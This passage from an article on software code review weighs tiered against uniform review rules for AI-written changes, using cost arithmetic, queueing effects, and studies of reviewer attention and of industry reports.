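The possible losses total 70 × 1 + 25 × 60 + 5 × 500 = 4,070 hours. The expected loss in the first row is 4% of that, because 5% of changes have a defect and light checks miss 80% of those defects. The tiered total is the sum of 9.8 hours for low-risk changes, 55 for medium-risk changes and 32.5 for high-risk changes.

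The light and full uniform rules cost almost the same. Tiered rules cost 44% less than the cheaper of the two.

The tiered rule lets through more defects than fully checking every change, but 2.8 of its 3.3 weekly defects are in low-risk changes and take an hour each to deal with. A team that compared the two rules by their revert rates would probably make the wrong choice and check everything.

Most of the saving comes from the five high-risk changes. If the team dropped the middle tier and gave medium-risk changes a light check, the total would rise only to 104.8 hours. Two tiers, or even a uniform rule with a short list of exceptions, can therefore work nearly as well as three tiers.

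### When the labels are wrong

Suppose the team labels one high-risk change in ten as low-risk. Each mistake saves 3.9 hours of checking but adds 0.05 × 0.7 × 500 = 17.5 hours of expected loss, for a net loss of 13.6 hours. The team makes one such mistake every two weeks, which raises the weekly total from 97.3 to 104.1 hours. Even if it labelled every high-risk change as low-risk, the weekly total would be 165.3 hours, slightly less than under any uniform rule.

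This reassuring result depends on the 500-hour loss. If a defect in a high-risk change would cost 5,000 hours, mistakes matter much more:

| Rule | Total with a 500-hour loss | Total with a 5,000-hour loss |
|---|---|---|
| Light for everything | 172.8 | 1,072.8 |
| Full for everything | 181.4 | 631.4 |
| Heavy for everything | 420.35 | 532.85 |
| Tiered, correct labels | 97.3 | 209.8 |
| Tiered, one high-risk change in ten labelled low | 104.1 | 295.35 |

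With the larger loss, mislabelling one high-risk change in ten adds about 86 hours a week, more than the team spends on all its checks. If the team mislabels a quarter of its high-risk changes, the mistakes account for about half of the total hours. At 38%, the total hours under tiers equal the total from giving every change a heavy check.

Expected cost also understates the danger of very large losses. A loss of 5,000 hours is two to three years of one person's work, and a small company might not survive it. Such a company could reasonably spend more on protection than the average loss would justify.

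Overly cautious labels also waste time, almost four hours for each low-risk change that gets a heavy check. With the 500-hour loss, labelling one low-risk change in ten as high-risk would lose 27 hours a week, about four times as much as labelling one high-risk change in ten as low-risk. At that loss, a classifier should choose the heavy check when the chance that a change is high-risk is above about 22%. With the 5,000-hour loss, the threshold falls to about 2%. Sending every doubtful change to a specialist is sensible for payments and customer data, but wasteful as a general policy.

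### Uniform review when volume rises

At 200 changes a week, the uniform rule of fully checking every change would take 200 hours. The tiered rule would take 104 hours, about as long as the uniform rule took for 100 changes.

Some teams have already seen their volume double. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* gives the exact 2025 figures for teams with high AI use: 98% more merged pull requests per developer and a 91% longer median review. The company's 2026 update, Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), covers 22,000 developers and compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest. Merged pull requests per developer rose only 16.2%, but the median review time rose 441.5%. Teams also merged 31.3% more pull requests without any review by a person or an AI. (Faros warns that the two reports cover different sets of companies, so the fall from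 98% to 16.2% isn't a reliable trend.)

Faros thinks reviews take longer largely because AI-written code arrives in poor condition. Some of the increase could simply be queueing. In the simplest model of a queue, where changes arrive at random and reviews vary in length,

*average time in review* = 1 ÷ (*capacity* − *arrivals*)

Suppose a team can review 120 changes in a 40-hour week and receives 100. The average change takes two hours to get through review. If arrivals rise by 16% to 116, the average rises fivefold to ten hours, even though the code is no worse. If the team then lets 12 of the 116 changes skip the queue, the average for the rest falls to two and a half hours. Real queues are more complicated, but this shows why exempting a few harmless changes can shorten the wait for all the others.

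Faros' figures on failures are harder to accept. It reports that incidents per pull request rose 242.7% while monthly incidents rose 57.9%. If both figures came from the same teams, the number of pull requests would have fallen by more than half, yet merges per developer went up. The figures may come from different companies, or they may be averages that a few teams with few earlier incidents could distort. Faros also reports only the measures that had a statistically significant relationship with AI use, which leaves out any that AI use didn't seem to affect. It has an interest in the subject because it sells a platform for managing AI coding.

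DORA, Google Cloud's research programme on software delivery, also describes two "taxes" in its latest report, *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026). The "verification tax" is the time developers spend checking AI-written code, and the "instability tax" is the cost of additional failures. The accompanying sample calculation assumes that a company increases its deployments from 50 to 56 a year and that the share causing a failure rises from 5% to 6%. If each failure takes four hours to recover from and each hour loses $100,000, the annual cost of failures rises from $1 million to $1.344 million, a $344,000 increase that InfoQ (2026) highlights.

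DORA's failure rate corresponds to *p* × (1 − *d*) in the formula above, since it counts only defects that got past the checks. At the old failure rate, the six extra deployments would have added $120,000, so about two thirds of the increase comes from the higher failure rate. But Google assumed these inputs for illustration. In the same example, Google, which sells AI services, values the developer time that AI saves at $11 million.

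The measurements behind the report are older. Google's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) reports that DORA's last annual survey, run in June and July 2025, associated greater AI use with both higher throughput and less stable releases. *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026) reports that there will be no survey for 2026. Circei runs a company that sells engineering analytics, and he advises readers to discount what such vendors say, including his own company.

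DORA and Faros disagree about whether good engineering practices protect a team. DORA (Google Cloud, 2025) concluded that strong automated tests and fast feedback help teams avoid instability as volume rises, while Faros found the same deterioration in mature organisations as elsewhere. Faros argues that surveys record perceptions, and METR found in a 2025 trial that developers misjudged their own speed. But Faros' own figures are inconsistent, so it would be unwise to conclude that tests don't help. Spotify adjusted its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity when its monthly merged changes more than doubled, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

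### One company's reviewers

The best independent evidence is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at an anonymous software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. By April 2026, developers were submitting 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but the company had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

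| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

Because the volume of pull requests had tripled, the number with a written human comment rose by about two thirds. Most of that increase came from having more reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but silently approved about twice as many as before. Reviewers seem to have had a nearly fixed amount of careful attention to give, and they approved most of the extra work without comment.

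Late in the period, the company began letting an automated system approve some changes. Before that, much of the decline in human review seems to have been unplanned. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can merge without a human reviewer, and track what people no longer read. Otherwise, reviewers under pressure can each decide what to skip, turning a uniform rule into informal tiers.

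Fewer human reviews didn't produce an obvious rise in failures. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The lost reviews may have caught few problems, or AI reviewers may have replaced them adequately. But the researchers had no data on incidents, and they say their measures would miss some defects and long-term maintenance problems.

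### How much a reviewer can read

The cost model treats the share of defects caught, *d*, as constant, but long reviews probably reduce it. *A practical guide to risk-based code review* (Buenahora, 2026) summarises a SmartBear study of 2,500 reviews at the network-equipment company Cisco. Reviewers became much worse at finding defects once a single session went past 200–400 lines, or once their pace exceeded roughly 500 lines per hour. At 500 lines an hour and no more than 400 lines a sitting, a 1,000-line change takes two hours, split over at least three sittings.

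The study predates AI coding tools, and SmartBear sells review software. Nobody knows how many defects the code contained, so reviewers may have found fewer per line in long changes partly because some of that code was simpler. The limits are best treated as a rough guide.

Salesforce saw something similar when AI tools increased its code volume by about 30%. Appajodu and Boyapati report in *Scaling Code Reviews* that pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines, yet the time spent reviewing the largest ones stopped rising and sometimes fell. They concluded that reviewers were no longer engaging properly with those changes.

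At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which is still well within the SmartBear limits. Reviewers there were therefore more likely to run out of attention because of the number of pull requests than the length of any one.

Reviewers are also commenting less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted human comments per thousand lines in the pull requests that people reviewed. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with traceable AI use and 46% for the rest. The fall in both groups suggests that a large volume of AI-written code may reduce the attention reviewers give to human-written code. Other possible explanations include longer changes and AI reviewers raising the simple points first.

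In the shop's example, a reviewer who spends six minutes on a change has done a light check, even if the policy requires a full one. The shop then has the same failures it would have under the light rule, while believing it is protected by the full one. This does the most harm on high-risk changes, where a careful reading would have saved the most.

AI reviewers can help, but they also give people more to read. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, their maintainers reviewed about 14% more comments per pull request and about 10% more pull requests. A team that adds an AI reviewer to its lightest tier should count the time people spend on its comments.

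### What tiers add to the cost

Someone has to maintain the classifier. Vercel needed about three weeks to tune its classifier's prompt, and a new model or a reorganised codebase can require more work. Suppose maintenance takes the shop four hours a week. With 100 changes, tiers save about 75 hours, far more than maintenance takes. A team with ten changes in the same proportions would save about 7.5 hours and spend more than half of that on the classifier. A fixed list of sensitive files needs less maintenance but misses sensitive code in unexpected places.

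People will also disagree about labels. Vercel, for example, classifies refactoring as low-risk. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers rated how ready they were to accept changes without further explanation once the automatic tests had passed. They were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human-written ones for all eight types of change, and the largest drop was for refactoring that supposedly preserved behaviour. For that type, 146 respondents rated the AI-written version lower than the human-written one, and 21 rated it higher. This may be prejudice against AI, but it is also hard to confirm by reading that a large refactoring preserves behaviour.

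A routine update can be risky too. Buenahora describes how the software company Tealium upgraded a library and found, in a week of load tests, that the new version had halved performance. A label based on the few edited lines would have missed this. Teams need a quick way to settle disputes over which tier a change belongs in, such as letting either the author or the reviewer move it to a stricter tier without the other's agreement.

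If the tier depends on size, authors can avoid review by splitting their work. Tealium flags pull requests of more than 1,000 lines, and authors can clear the flag by dividing the change. This often helps, since smaller changes are easier for reviewers to understand. But if the shop automatically approved anything under 100 lines, an author could divide a new refund system into eight parts and no colleague would read the whole.

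It isn't clear how often people split tasks to get lighter review. He and colleagues looked for splitting at a company that had made merged pull requests a target, and found that the typical pull request had become larger. But the company hadn't offered lighter review for small changes, so the incentive was different. The safest approach is to set the tier by what the whole task affects and apply it to every part.

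Even honest small changes can be dangerous in combination. Suppose one developer makes the shop's website store a copy of each order page so that the page loads faster when the same customer returns. On the same day, another developer lets visitors share stored pages, after checking that they are all product pages. Each change is harmless on its own, but together they can show one customer's order to another.

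The number of pairs grows faster than the number of changes. Seventy low-risk changes a week form 2,415 pairs. If one pair in 100,000 causes a 500-hour failure, the expected loss is about 12 hours a week. With 140 changes, there are 9,730 pairs and the expected loss is about 49 hours. A uniform light check has the same weakness, but people who read most of their team's changes have some chance of noticing a conflict. A tiered team can partly replace that reading by testing recent changes together and having someone read the week's merges to sensitive parts of the system.

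That reading also spreads knowledge of the system. Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that developers used to learn how a system fitted together by reading each other's changes. If the shop's developers see only the difficult 30% of changes, they may become worse at judging them. If the heavy check therefore caught 70% of defects instead of 90%, the tiered total would rise from 97.3 to 122.3 hours a week, a much larger increase than mislabelling one high-risk change in ten causes. Nobody has measured the real effect, so a team should have people read a sample of its low-risk changes.

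The last problem is pressure to loosen the rules. Suppose the shop starts giving its high-risk changes a light check. It saves 19.5 hours of checking a week, or 78 hours over four weeks, and everyone can see the saving. The expected loss rises by 350 hours over the same period, but this comes from rare failures. If the shop makes 20 high-risk changes in those four weeks and each has a 4% chance of failure, there is a 44% chance that none of them fails. The team could easily conclude that the stricter rule was unnecessary.

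A target for automatic approvals, such as Intercom's, adds to this pressure. To guard against it, the shop could require evidence from a sample of human-reviewed changes before loosening a threshold, and let people tighten one immediately after a failure.

### The case for one rule in a small team

Many small teams would gain very little from tiers. Suppose three developers make ten changes a week to an internal tool, nine of them low-risk and one medium-risk. The team would spend 3.76 hours a week with a light check for everything and 3.46 hours with tiers. The 18 minutes saved would be lost if the team took two minutes to label each change.

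A uniform rule is also easy to remember and enforce, and nobody can mislabel a change because there are no labels to assign. In a team of three, the reviewer often knows what the author is trying to do, so a full review takes less effort than it would for a stranger. Each review also teaches a large part of the team about the code.

*Pomona* (2026) describes a team at Bloomberg, the financial data company, where an AI tool submitted 39 pull requests to improve the team's code and a person reviewed every one. The team merged 32, of which 25 needed no discussion beyond the mandatory review. With so few changes, reviewing them all caused little trouble. Automatic approval might have merged the seven that the team rejected, some of which were duplicates.

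The right uniform rule depends on what the team is building. Osmani argues that a solo developer with no users can let AI do almost all the reviewing if the tests are real. Nobody else needs to learn the code, and a failure harms nobody else. One such developer, Kun Chen, merges around 40 pull requests a day. He writes detailed plans for his agents and has an automated gate check the results. A three-person company that processes payments is also small, but its standard rule should be a full check.

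A team can also require the same approval for every change and vary only how closely people review it. At Cortex, which sells tools for managing software services, a person still approves every change, but a review bot recommends how much attention each one needs, from minimal to high. This saves less time than automatic approval, but if the bot underrates a change, a person still reviews it, though less thoroughly.

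The main exception is a change that could cause a disaster. Suppose one of the small team's ten weekly changes could lose the team 500 hours. On average, the team would lose 20.1 hours to that change with a light check and 6.5 with a heavy one. A short written list covering payments, permissions and permanent deletion is enough to get this saving without a classifier, as long as somebody keeps the list up to date.

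A team's old habits become dangerous as its project grows. According to Osmani, teams often keep them for a few months too long after a project gains users. Tiered rules become worth considering when the review queue starts delaying urgent work, or when reviewers begin approving changes they haven't had time to read.
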